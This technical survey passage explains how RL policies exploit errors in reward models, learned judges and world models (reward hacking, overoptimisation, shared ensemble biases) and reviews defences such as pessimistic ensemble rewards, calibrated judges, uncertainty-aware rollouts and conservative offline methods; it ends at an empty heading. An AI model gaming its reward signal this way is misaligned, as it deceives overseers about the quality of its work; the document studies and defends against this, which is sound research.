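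A policy trained to maximize average reward doesn't need to avoid noise, because noise cancels out over many answers. Epistemic uncertainty is more dangerous because it marks the answers where a reward model may be badly wrong in one direction. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards for both noise and epistemic uncertainty. This is cautious, but it could steer a policy away from jokes and opinions on which people differ.

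### Ways to get an estimate

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is with an *ensemble*. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and measures how much their scores differ. Five full models need about five times the memory and computation of one. Adding small modules to a shared model saves memory, but the developer still has to run each version on every answer.

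In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one language model three output layers, each producing its own score, and used the lowest score. The true reward was similar to that from three separate models. But the three scores are more likely to share errors than scores from separate models, because they come from the same internal features.

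A *Bayesian last layer* needs only one reward model. The model summarises an answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer turns this into a score using learned weights. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate how well the training data determine those weights for a new answer with embedding *e*:

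$$U=b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_ie_i^\top$$

The sum runs over the embeddings in the training data, λ is a constant that keeps *M* invertible, and *b* sets the scale. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and length 1, and λ and *b* are both 1. If 100 training answers lie along the first dimension and one lies along the second, a new answer has an uncertainty of 0.10 if it lies along the first and 0.71 if it lies along the second.

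The trainer computes the inverse of *M* once. Estimating the uncertainty for an embedding of 4,096 numbers then takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with about 7 billion for each token that a 7-billion-parameter reward model processes. But the estimate covers only the last layer, so an exploit with nearly the same embedding as a good answer will have low uncertainty.

A *distributional reward model* outputs a range of possible rewards instead of one number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that learns the quantiles of the reward, so that the trainer can optimise the lower ones. This method needs only one model, but it learns the range from the ratings in the training data. The range may therefore reflect disagreement among raters, and it need not widen on unfamiliar answers.

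### A pessimistic reward

Hahami and colleagues derive the reward that an uncertain answer should earn by imagining an adversary. Let *p* be the distribution of possible rewards for the answer, such as five ensemble scores with equal probability. The adversary may replace *p* with a worse distribution *Q*, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The *effective reward* is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

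$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

The solution follows from the inequality behind the KL budget. Applying it to *Q* and *p*, with −*r*/β as the function, then multiplying by β and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\ \ge\ -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The right-hand side does not depend on *Q*, and the two sides are equal when *Q* multiplies the probability of each reward by a factor proportional to *e*^(−*r*/β). The effective reward is therefore

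$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had earlier tested three separate rules for combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. All three follow from this formula. When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change *p*, and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, changes are almost free, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. Between these extremes, the formula expands to

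$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\dots$$

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ a measure of skew. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, which leaves exactly the third rule.

Suppose five reward models score an answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.5. The mean is 1.7 and the sample variance is 0.455.

| β | Adversary's weight on the 0.5 score | Exact effective reward | Gaussian formula, μ − σ²/2β |
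|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.66 | −0.58 |

If all five models score a second answer 1.6, the disputed answer has the higher mean, but the second has the higher effective reward at β = 1. Preferring the second answer is right if the one low score reflects a real fault in the disputed answer, but if that score is wrong, the penalty discourages a good answer.

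At β = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives a value below every score in the ensemble. Four close scores and an outlier are far from normally distributed, and the formula omits the higher-order terms that would correct for this. The exact value cannot fall below the lowest score or exceed it by more than β log 5, which is 0.16 here. Hahami and colleagues point out the Gaussian formula's failure but still recommend it for small ensembles, because the higher-order terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance has a typical error of 71% when estimated from five scores. A developer who wants a small β can use the exact formula, or use the lowest score whenever the Gaussian formula gives a value below it.

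Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty to avoid tuning a second number. This can make the variance penalty very large. With best-of-*n* sampling, Coste and colleagues got the best results by subtracting 0.5 times the variance, which corresponds to β = 1. They used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for reinforcement learning, and setting β to that value would multiply the variance by 50. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

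Pessimism is also a choice, since Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, from a Bayesian argument that assumes no adversary, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. The argument for pessimism is that training pushes a policy toward overrated answers, so an uncertain high score is more likely to be too high than too low.

### When every model makes the same error

Now suppose the fifth model makes the same mistake as the others, so all five score the answer 2.0 when it is really worth 0.5. The mean and the minimum are then both 2.0, and the penalty is zero, so the effective reward is also 2.0 for any β.

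Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error shared by every model. The scores would be the same if an answer's true quality were 1.5 lower and every model's error 1.5 higher, so distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measurement.

Partly shared errors weaken an ensemble in proportion to their correlation. If *J* models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as this number of independent models would:

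$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and 100 are worth just under 2. Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models and found that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent ones. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble used for training grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

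### What experiments with ensembles found

In an early study, Coste and colleagues trained sets of five reward models on labels from a larger gold model, and in some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-*n* sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance prevented overoptimisation completely, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy.

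In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences and got less reassuring results. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

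Ensembles were stronger when their members differed in pretraining. Summaries that such an ensemble selected by best-of-*n* won 90% of comparisons against the starting model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Even the varied ensembles shared errors. In one task, the share of chatbot answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after training. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded general quality, and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles disagree mostly near the boundary between good and bad answers. Far from the training data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

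The source of the labels may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Randomly reversed labels tend to make reward models err in different ways, which an ensemble can detect. Human raters may share a slight preference for lists or long answers, and every model trained on their ratings can learn it.

Later work has found no clearly better way to combine the scores. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining scores from five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each maths problem. None reliably selected better answers than the plain mean, though the ensemble beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points. The policy answered correctly in only 3% of its attempts, so small differences between the rules would have been hard to detect.

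Zhang, Ton and colleagues tried to make pessimism less severe. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 3, and another scores them 3 and 1. If each answer is given its minimum score, a policy that alternates between them gets an average reward of 1, even though its average is 2 under either model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues therefore look for the single reward function, among those consistent with the data, that is worst for the policy as a whole, instead of assuming the worst about each answer separately.

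### Calibration while the policy changes

A judge can also express uncertainty directly by giving the probability that an answer is correct. If these probabilities are calibrated and the policy maximises average reward, they can serve as rewards without a further penalty for uncertainty, since an answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.6. But calibration holds only for a particular mix of answers, and training changes the mix. The policy can move towards a rare style that the judge overrates, just as it could with the reward model that had a low average error.

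*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured a judge's calibration during training. The judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that a final answer is correct without seeing the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked it each question with the options in both orders, averaged the results, and adjusted the log-odds with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. For example, the adjustment turns a raw probability of 0.50 into 0.36. They then kept the adjustment fixed while training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps.

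| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge's probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by 0.074 on average, about half the ordinary judge's 0.141. The calibrated probabilities were slightly too low throughout the run, so the policy showed no sign of exploiting the judge.

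The result is good evidence that a learned judge can match an answer key over a short run, but weaker evidence that calibration helps. The calibrated judge's lead over the ordinary judge was within the margin of error. The update also used only the differences between scores for answers to the same problem, so adding the same amount to all of those scores would not have changed it. The judge was much larger than the policy, and each reward was tested in only one run. The runs may also have been too short to reveal exploitation, which began only after about 1,500 steps in the experiments by Fu and colleagues.

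The judge's calibration failed on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy of the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it mostly got wrong. The judge gave the answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were. This policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, and one trained on the same problems with the answer key scored 75.3%, a difference that was also within the margin of error.

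A drop in the share of correct answers is enough to cause such overconfidence. About 36% of the labelled answers used for calibration were correct. If only 17% of answers are correct, the same evidence that gave a probability of 0.50 should give about 0.27. The two fitted numbers stay fixed, so they cannot correct for this. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting them on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. A developer would have to repeat the refitting whenever the policy or the problems changed much.

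### Why a world model can seem certain when it is wrong

Ensembles of world models have a further weakness, because each prediction starts from an earlier one. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in the Dreamer agents. It compresses camera images into a compact internal summary, called a *latent state*, and predicts how that state will change. The researchers trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed.

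They then compared the world model's 50-step rollouts with the results of the same actions in the actual task environment, on four simulated robot tasks. When a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, even as the predicted body positions drifted further from the actual ones. The world model also predicted more reward than the actions earned.

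The likely cause is that the world model pulls rollouts back towards states that are common in its training data. Suppose a robot is falling over, but nearly all the recordings show it running. The world model may predict a state slightly closer to running, then another, until the simulated robot is running again. The five networks agree at each later step because they were trained on plenty of running data, so their agreement is not evidence that the robot could have recovered from the fall. In tasks where familiar behaviour earns high rewards, this error also inflates the rollout's predicted reward.

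A world model that predicted joint positions and speeds directly did not behave this way. Its predictions became unstable in unfamiliar states and its uncertainty stayed high. Infoprop, which uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout, worked well with models of that kind, but the same rule could let a Dreamer rollout continue long after it had stopped matching the real environment. Berger and colleagues used relatively small models, so larger ones may behave differently, and they inferred the pull towards familiar states partly from two-dimensional plots.

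### Carrying doubt along the rollout

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, try to repair this in two steps. First, they train the world model to report how much evidence supports each prediction, separately from what it predicts. If the total evidence for a state and action is *S*, the *doubt* is

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

where *W* is a constant. With *W* = 2, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01 and evidence of 2 gives 0.5. A penalty during training pushes the evidence towards zero except where recorded experience supports it. A prediction can then be sharp and still have high doubt.

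Second, they carry the doubt at each step forward to later steps. A step with doubt *u* has a *trust* of (1 − *u*)/(1 − ε), where ε is the lowest doubt allowed, and the trust in a later step is the product of all the trusts before it. With ε = 0.01, one step with a doubt of 0.5 roughly halves the trust in everything after it, even if the rollout then returns to familiar states. Fifteen steps with a doubt of 0.05 have a similar effect.

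Wen and colleagues tested the measure on four world models. When they replaced an agent's planned actions with random ones, it rose on every task, and by more than any alternative. On a simulated running robot, for instance, it rose to 2.33 times its normal level in one world model, while the best alternative rose to 1.14 times. In one test, discarding the fifth of simulated steps with the highest uncertainty removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when they used only each step's own uncertainty.

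There is less evidence that acting on trust estimates improves decisions. In one pair of runs in a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when its uncertainty stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 for the same agent without this rule.

Trust also affects training, but it does not remove the world model's bias. When trust in a step is low, the trainer gives less weight to the simulated rewards that follow and more to the critic's estimate at that point. Wen and colleagues prove that, with fixed trust levels, the critic converges to the policy's value inside the world model. If the world model contains an exploit, lower trust may slow the critic in learning the exploit's value, but it does not change the value the critic finally learns. Correcting that value requires new data from the environment.

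### Choosing a response

A trainer can respond to high uncertainty in four main ways.

| Response | Effect on training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise | Makes uncertain behaviour less attractive | Discourages good behaviour that is merely new |
| Down-weight | Makes uncertain predictions count less in the update | Slows learning in new situations |
| Stop the rollout | Removes later simulated steps | Leaves the rest of the return to a critic or a fixed value |
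| Get a real label | Replaces the prediction with evidence | Costs time and money |

An uncertainty penalty suits cases where the policy could learn to exploit the component's errors, because it lowers the reward for outputs the component is uncertain about. Under GRPO, the penalty works only if uncertainty differs between answers to the same prompt, since subtracting the group mean cancels a penalty that is equal for all of them. If all eight patches pass their tests, the original rule's division by the group's standard deviation magnifies tiny differences in the penalty, just as it does with a judge's scores, and the policy learns to write the patches the ensemble is least uncertain about.

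Down-weighting an uncertain prediction can mean multiplying either its reward or its training loss by a trust value. Multiplying the reward is pessimistic only when the reward is positive. If a simulated crash has a reward of −10 and the trust value is 0.3, the weighted reward is only −3, so uncertainty makes the crash look safer. Developers can avoid this by shifting rewards so that the lowest is zero. Multiplying the training loss makes the whole prediction count less in training, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

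Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, used the second kind on a real robot hand. Their world model predicts only one step ahead, and an *uncertainty gate* between 0 and 1 multiplies the loss on its predictions:

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{(u-\tau)/\beta}}$$

Here *u* is the disagreement among several world models, τ is a threshold, and β sets how gradually the gate closes. A prediction gets half its full weight at the threshold and 12% at 2β above it. The trainer also penalises the policy for uncertainty and for entering situations where a human operator would probably take over.

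The robot picked up an irregular toy brick in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 of 30 for a similar system without a world model. It completed a three-stage drawer task in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 of 20 for the other system. These comparisons test the whole world model, including the prediction of human takeovers, so they do not isolate the gate's contribution.

Stopping a rollout early is well suited to long rollouts, where one bad prediction spoils the steps after it. The trainer still has to assign a value to the missing steps. Using the critic's estimate means relying on another learned component at a state that may not be real, while a low fixed value discourages the policy from going there.

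Only real labels reduce the uncertainty itself. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study of language reward models in which labelling the answers on which an ensemble disagreed most worked no better than labelling answers chosen at random. The members of that ensemble shared a pretrained model, which may have limited how much their disagreement revealed. Choosing answers by disagreement also misses errors that all the models share, so some of the labelling budget has to go to answers on which they agree.

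## Choosing between these limits and conservative offline methods

Real labels can correct an uncertain prediction, but some developers cannot collect more. *Offline reinforcement learning* deals with that situation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as learning from a fixed dataset that another policy, the *behaviour policy*, collected beforehand. In *online* reinforcement learning, the latest policy keeps collecting new data. A hospital, for example, may hold years of treatment records but cannot let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

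Offline training lacks the new experience that corrects a critic's overestimates in online training. As Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a policy that maximises a critic's predictions tends to choose actions that the critic overrates. When an online policy tries such an action, it earns less than predicted, and training on that result lowers the prediction. A fixed dataset may contain no such trial, in which case the error remains and bootstrapping spreads it to the value estimates for earlier states.

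### Two options, one of them rarely tried

Suppose a company has records of two ways to repair a machine. Engineers tried option A 1,000 times and it worked 600 times. They tried option B four times and it worked three times. Hoeffding's inequality gives a range for the true success rate after *n* independent trials with an observed rate of *p̂*:

$$\hat p\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With δ = 0.05, the range contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

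| Option | Trials | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 1 |

A learner that compares the averages picks B, while a pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds and picks A. An online learner can try B. If B's true rate is 0.50, a hundred trials produce about ten fewer successful repairs than A would. If the true rate is 0.75, they produce about 15 more, and the company can keep using B.

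Trusting the averages gets riskier as the number of rarely tried options grows. An option with a true success rate of 0.50 has a 31% chance of succeeding in at least three of four trials. Among 20 such options, at least one will almost certainly look better than A. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls it *spurious correlation* when the learner selects an option because its few trials happened to go well.

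Many online algorithms do the reverse of pessimism. They add an exploration bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value and choose the option with the highest upper bound. Jin and colleagues point out that their pessimistic penalty is this bonus with its sign flipped. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses both signs in one system. Before each action, its agent simulates several candidates a few steps ahead and adds up the predicted rewards. Inside the world model, it subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty, so the policy trains on more reliable rollouts. In the real environment, it adds a multiple of the uncertainty, so the agent collects data where the world model is weak and the predicted reward is high. Offline training collects no new data, so it can only subtract. Adding *COPlanner* to existing methods nearly doubled their data efficiency.

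### What pessimism guarantees

The benefit of pessimism is easiest to prove for a single decision. Let μ(*a*) be the true value of option *a*, *μ̂*(*a*) its estimate, and Γ(*a*) a margin that the estimation error never exceeds. Let *a\** be the best option and *â* the one with the highest *μ̂* − Γ. Then

$$\mu(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ \mu(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

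The pessimistic learner therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best option. By the same steps, a learner that picks the highest average can lose up to Γ(*a\**) + Γ(*â*), which also depends on the margin of the option it chose, *â*. That option may be the one with the least data.

For the two repairs, Γ is 0.04 for A and 0.68 for B. The guarantee limits the loss to 0.09 if A is best and to 1.36 if B is best. The second limit is uninformative because success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can never exceed 1. If B's true success rate is 0.75, the pessimistic learner keeps losing 0.15 per repair and cannot detect this from the records.

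Jin and colleagues prove the same kind of result for tasks with *H* steps:

$$\text{loss}\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the best policy, π\*, would reach, so the dataset has to cover only those. With that coverage, in a class of environments with a linear structure, the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded rollouts, so 100 times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. No offline method can do much better in that class.

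The theorem also requires that, with high probability, Γ exceed the error for all states and actions at once. Jin and colleagues construct such a margin for the linear class, and it has the same form as the last-layer uncertainty estimate for reward models in the previous section. Nobody can prove that this margin is large enough for a neural network whose internal features are wrong.

Even ideal pessimism cannot replace missing data. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) constructs environments in which every offline method falls short of the best policy, however much data the behaviour policy collects. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the best policy spends 0.1% of its discounted time on actions missing from the data. By the paper's formula, the unavoidable worst-case loss is at least 0.54 times the largest one-step reward. That is about five times what the missing steps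 could earn by themselves, because a missing action can also be the only way to reach later rewards.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, builds pessimism into the critic. At each update it fits

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

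Here *D* is the dataset, μ now stands for the action probabilities of the current policy, and *y* is the usual bootstrapped target. The last term is the ordinary critic loss. The first term lowers the values of actions that the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the data. These two effects cancel where the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as in the data.

For a critic that stores a separate value for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives

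$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where π_β is the share of each action in the data. Suppose the policy currently chooses each of the two repairs half the time, and α is 0.01.

| Option | Share in the data | Share under the policy | Observed rate | CQL value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.6% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.605 |
| B | 0.4% | 50% | 0.75 | −0.495 |

The policy now shifts towards A. With α at 0.001, B would still have the higher value (0.626 against 0.600), so the result depends on α, which the developer has to choose.

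Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes the critic underestimate the policy's *average* value with high probability, but individual values can still be too high, as A's is in the table. The necessary α shrinks as the dataset grows. CQL adds fewer than 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm, and it often earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. On several datasets recorded from people, it was the only method tested to outperform plain imitation.

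The penalty depends on how rare an action is, regardless of how good it is. In the example, the critic's estimate for the half-and-half policy falls from 0.675 to 0.055, although A alone guarantees that policy about 0.3. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this underestimation by using several recorded rewards in a row before relying on the critic. The resulting values are closer to those of the behaviour policy. The method consistently did better than single-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets.

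### Making the simulator pessimistic

CQL learns only in recorded states. A world model can generate new ones, so the policy can discover behaviour that nobody recorded, but it can also discover the model's errors. *MOPO*, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), subtracts a penalty from every simulated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *u* is an upper limit on the error in the world model's prediction of the next state. A wrong prediction puts the policy in a state worth more or less than the true one. If rewards lie between −*r*_max and *r*_max and the discount factor is γ, this shifts the estimated return by at most γ*r*_max/(1 − γ) times the size of the error. When λ equals γ*r*_max/(1 − γ), the penalised return never exceeds the real return, so a policy that maximises it will do at least as well in the real environment as the penalised return predicts.

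The safe λ is very large. At γ = 0.99 and *r*_max = 1 it is 99, so an error of 0.01 cancels 99% of the maximum reward for a step. Yu, Thomas and colleagues instead set λ by hand. They also replace *u* with the largest standard deviation that any of several world models predicts for the next state, and they acknowledge that this substitute has no guarantee. It can be high where the environment is noisy but the models are accurate, and low where every model is wrong but predicts little variation.

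MOPO still worked well on tasks that required behavior beyond what the data showed. Yu, Thomas and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and rescored them with a reward for jumping. The best recorded run earned 1,809, MOPO reached 4,017, and the same world-model method without the penalty reached 2,971. When an ant robot had to run at an angle, MOPO earned 2,531 and the method without the penalty earned only 14. But on one D4RL dataset that included expert runs of the hopping robot, plain imitation scored 112 and MOPO scored 24, so imitation is worth trying first when the recordings are good.

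MOReL classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown instead of applying a penalty that grows with uncertainty. A pair is unknown if the predictions of any two world models differ by more than a threshold. If the simulated agent reaches an unknown pair, it moves to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step gives a reward of −κ.

Suppose a simulator predicts that a new route earns 1 per step forever, but its third step is uncertain, while a familiar route earns 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.9, the familiar route is worth 5. If MOPO's penalty on the uncertain step is 1, the new route is worth 9.19, so MOPO favors the new route. With κ = 1, MOReL values the new route at −4.58 and favors the familiar one. The new route is better if the simulator's later predictions hold, but not if the uncertain step ends in a fall.

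The absorbing state's reward also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction but sets this reward to zero. If ordinary steps had negative rewards, the policy could get a higher return by ending the rollout early, so it would learn to seek uncertainty. The developer can prevent this by setting the absorbing reward no higher than the lowest ordinary reward.

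Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with unprotected training in the same kind of world model. On three of four simulated robots, the unprotected policy improved for a few hundred updates and then quickly got worse. MOReL improved almost steadily, and its simulated return never rose far above the real one. Its results depended heavily on the source of the data. MOReL's walking robot scored 3,709 with recordings from a partly trained policy, but 1,290 with recordings from random behaviour. These world models predicted positions and speeds directly. The HALT rule may fail to act in models with a compressed internal state, where disagreement can fade while errors grow.

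### Doing without an uncertainty estimate

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that uncertainty estimates from deep networks are too unreliable to depend on. COMBO applies CQL's idea to a world model, lowering the critic's values on simulated states and actions and raising them on recorded ones:

$$\min_Q\ \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d_f}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

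Here ρ describes the states and actions that the policy reaches in the world model, *d* is their frequency in the recorded data, and *d_f* is a mixture of recorded and simulated data. If the critic has a separate value for each state-action pair, each update changes the target by −β(ρ − *d*)/*d_f*.

If half the training data come from rollouts of the current policy, COMBO lowers the estimated value of an action that appears only in simulation by 2β at each update, and doesn't penalise an action that is equally common in simulation and in the recordings. CQL's penalty grows without limit as an action gets rarer in the data. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, COMBO still underestimates the policy's value and is less pessimistic than CQL. COMBO had the highest score on 9 of 12 D4RL datasets for simulated robots. It penalises simulated experience that differs from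 the recordings instead of measuring uncertainty, so it also penalises correct simulations of new behaviour.

Researchers in this field commonly choose settings such as λ by running the trained policies in the real environment, which an offline developer supposedly cannot do. Published scores for "offline" methods therefore often depend on some feedback from the real environment. COMBO instead picks the setting that gives simulated actions the lowest values relative to recorded ones. That rule needs no real runs and guards against overestimates, but it cannot detect a setting that is too pessimistic.

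Developers need not choose only one of these methods. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts MOPO's penalty, MOReL's early stop and COMBO's critic update into one framework where developers can combine them.

### What a stronger penalty costs

A robot experiment shows how hard it is to choose λ. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (September 2026), Zymla, Thiele and Pitz trained a world model on about six million recorded steps of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, in a physics simulator. Following an earlier study, they then trained policies inside the world model with a MOPO penalty at several strengths and tested them in the physics simulator.

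Without the penalty, the policy earned a higher reward in the world model but visited more uncertain states. Raising λ lowered the reward in the world model and narrowed the gap between that reward and the reward in the physics simulator. The narrower gap is evidence of less exploitation, but it does not identify the best policy, since a robot that stood still might have no gap. To find the λ that gives the best walking, a developer has to measure walking outside the world model. Zymla and colleagues could do this easily because their "real" environment was itself a simulator.

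In the same study, a world model trained on eight-step predictions had a lower error over 32 steps than one trained on gradually longer predictions (0.274 against 0.288), but a higher error over 160 steps, the length of the rollouts used in policy training (0.458 against 0.389). An offline developer can check for this before training a policy by measuring error over the full rollout length on held-out recordings, if the recordings are long enough.

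### Averaging over possible worlds

Several world models can fit the same data and disagree about everything else. Offline pessimism prepares for the worst of them. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, prepare for the average:

$$\text{pessimistic: }\ \max_\pi\min_{m\in\mathcal M}J(\pi,m)\qquad\quad\text{Bayesian: }\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim P(m\mid D)}\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

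Here *J*(π, *m*) is the policy's return in world *m*, 𝓜 is the set of worlds consistent with the data, and *P*(*m* | *D*) is the *posterior*, the probability of world *m* given the data *D*. The policy also takes its own history as input, so it can act differently once its experience after deployment shows which world it is in.

They illustrate the difference with two slot machines and 100 pulls. The first machine pays out half the time, and the data contain only pulls of that machine. Reward models trained on the data disagree roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the policy always plays the first machine. The Bayesian policy tries the second machine briefly and then settles on whichever seems better.

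Suppose the policy follows a simple version of that strategy and plays the second machine ten times before choosing. If the second machine pays 90% of the time, the policy earns about 0.90 per pull, compared with 0.50 for the pessimist. If it pays 10% of the time, the policy earns about 0.46. The policy therefore risks losing 0.04 per pull for a chance to gain 0.40. In the example of the two repairs, a Bayesian who began by considering all success rates equally likely would now see a probability of about 66% that B is better than A, and would try B.

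This policy still relies on grounded feedback, which arrives after deployment. It fails if a single bad trial is fatal or if the task ends before it can use what it has learned. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring an uncertainty penalty where safety matters most.

### Why long rollouts helped

Removing the penalty brings back the critic's overestimates. Ni and colleagues control them with NEUBAY, an algorithm that simulates much further ahead. As with the *n*-step advantage, the critic's error counts for less when more rewards come before its prediction. At γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the error remains after 500 steps. But these rewards are simulated, so long rollouts replace the critic's error with the world model's, which helps only if the world model stays accurate.

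NEUBAY takes several measures to keep its rollouts accurate. It trains 100 world models and uses one for each whole rollout, so the policy can learn to recognise which world it faces. Layer normalisation limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions in one test began to diverge after about ten steps. A rollout stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Rollouts often lasted 64 to 512 steps.

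The stopping threshold had a dramatic effect. The table gives average scores on 12 D4RL robot datasets, on which 100 roughly matches an expert.

| Stop when disagreement exceeds this share of recorded steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 90% | 22.5 |

If each simulated step had an independent 10% chance of crossing the threshold, the average rollout would last only ten steps. The policy would then depend heavily on the critic, and Ni and colleagues found severe overestimates in the failed runs.

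This result seems to contradict the case for short rollouts in world models, but the settings differ. Janner and colleagues used fixed rollout lengths and kept collecting real data, which could correct the critic when it overrated an action. Offline, no new data corrects the critic, so there is more reason to rely on simulated rewards wherever the world models agree. NEUBAY also limits the world models' influence by stopping rollouts at unfamiliar points, and its best settings often drew more than half of the training data from real recordings.

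### How strong the evidence against pessimism is

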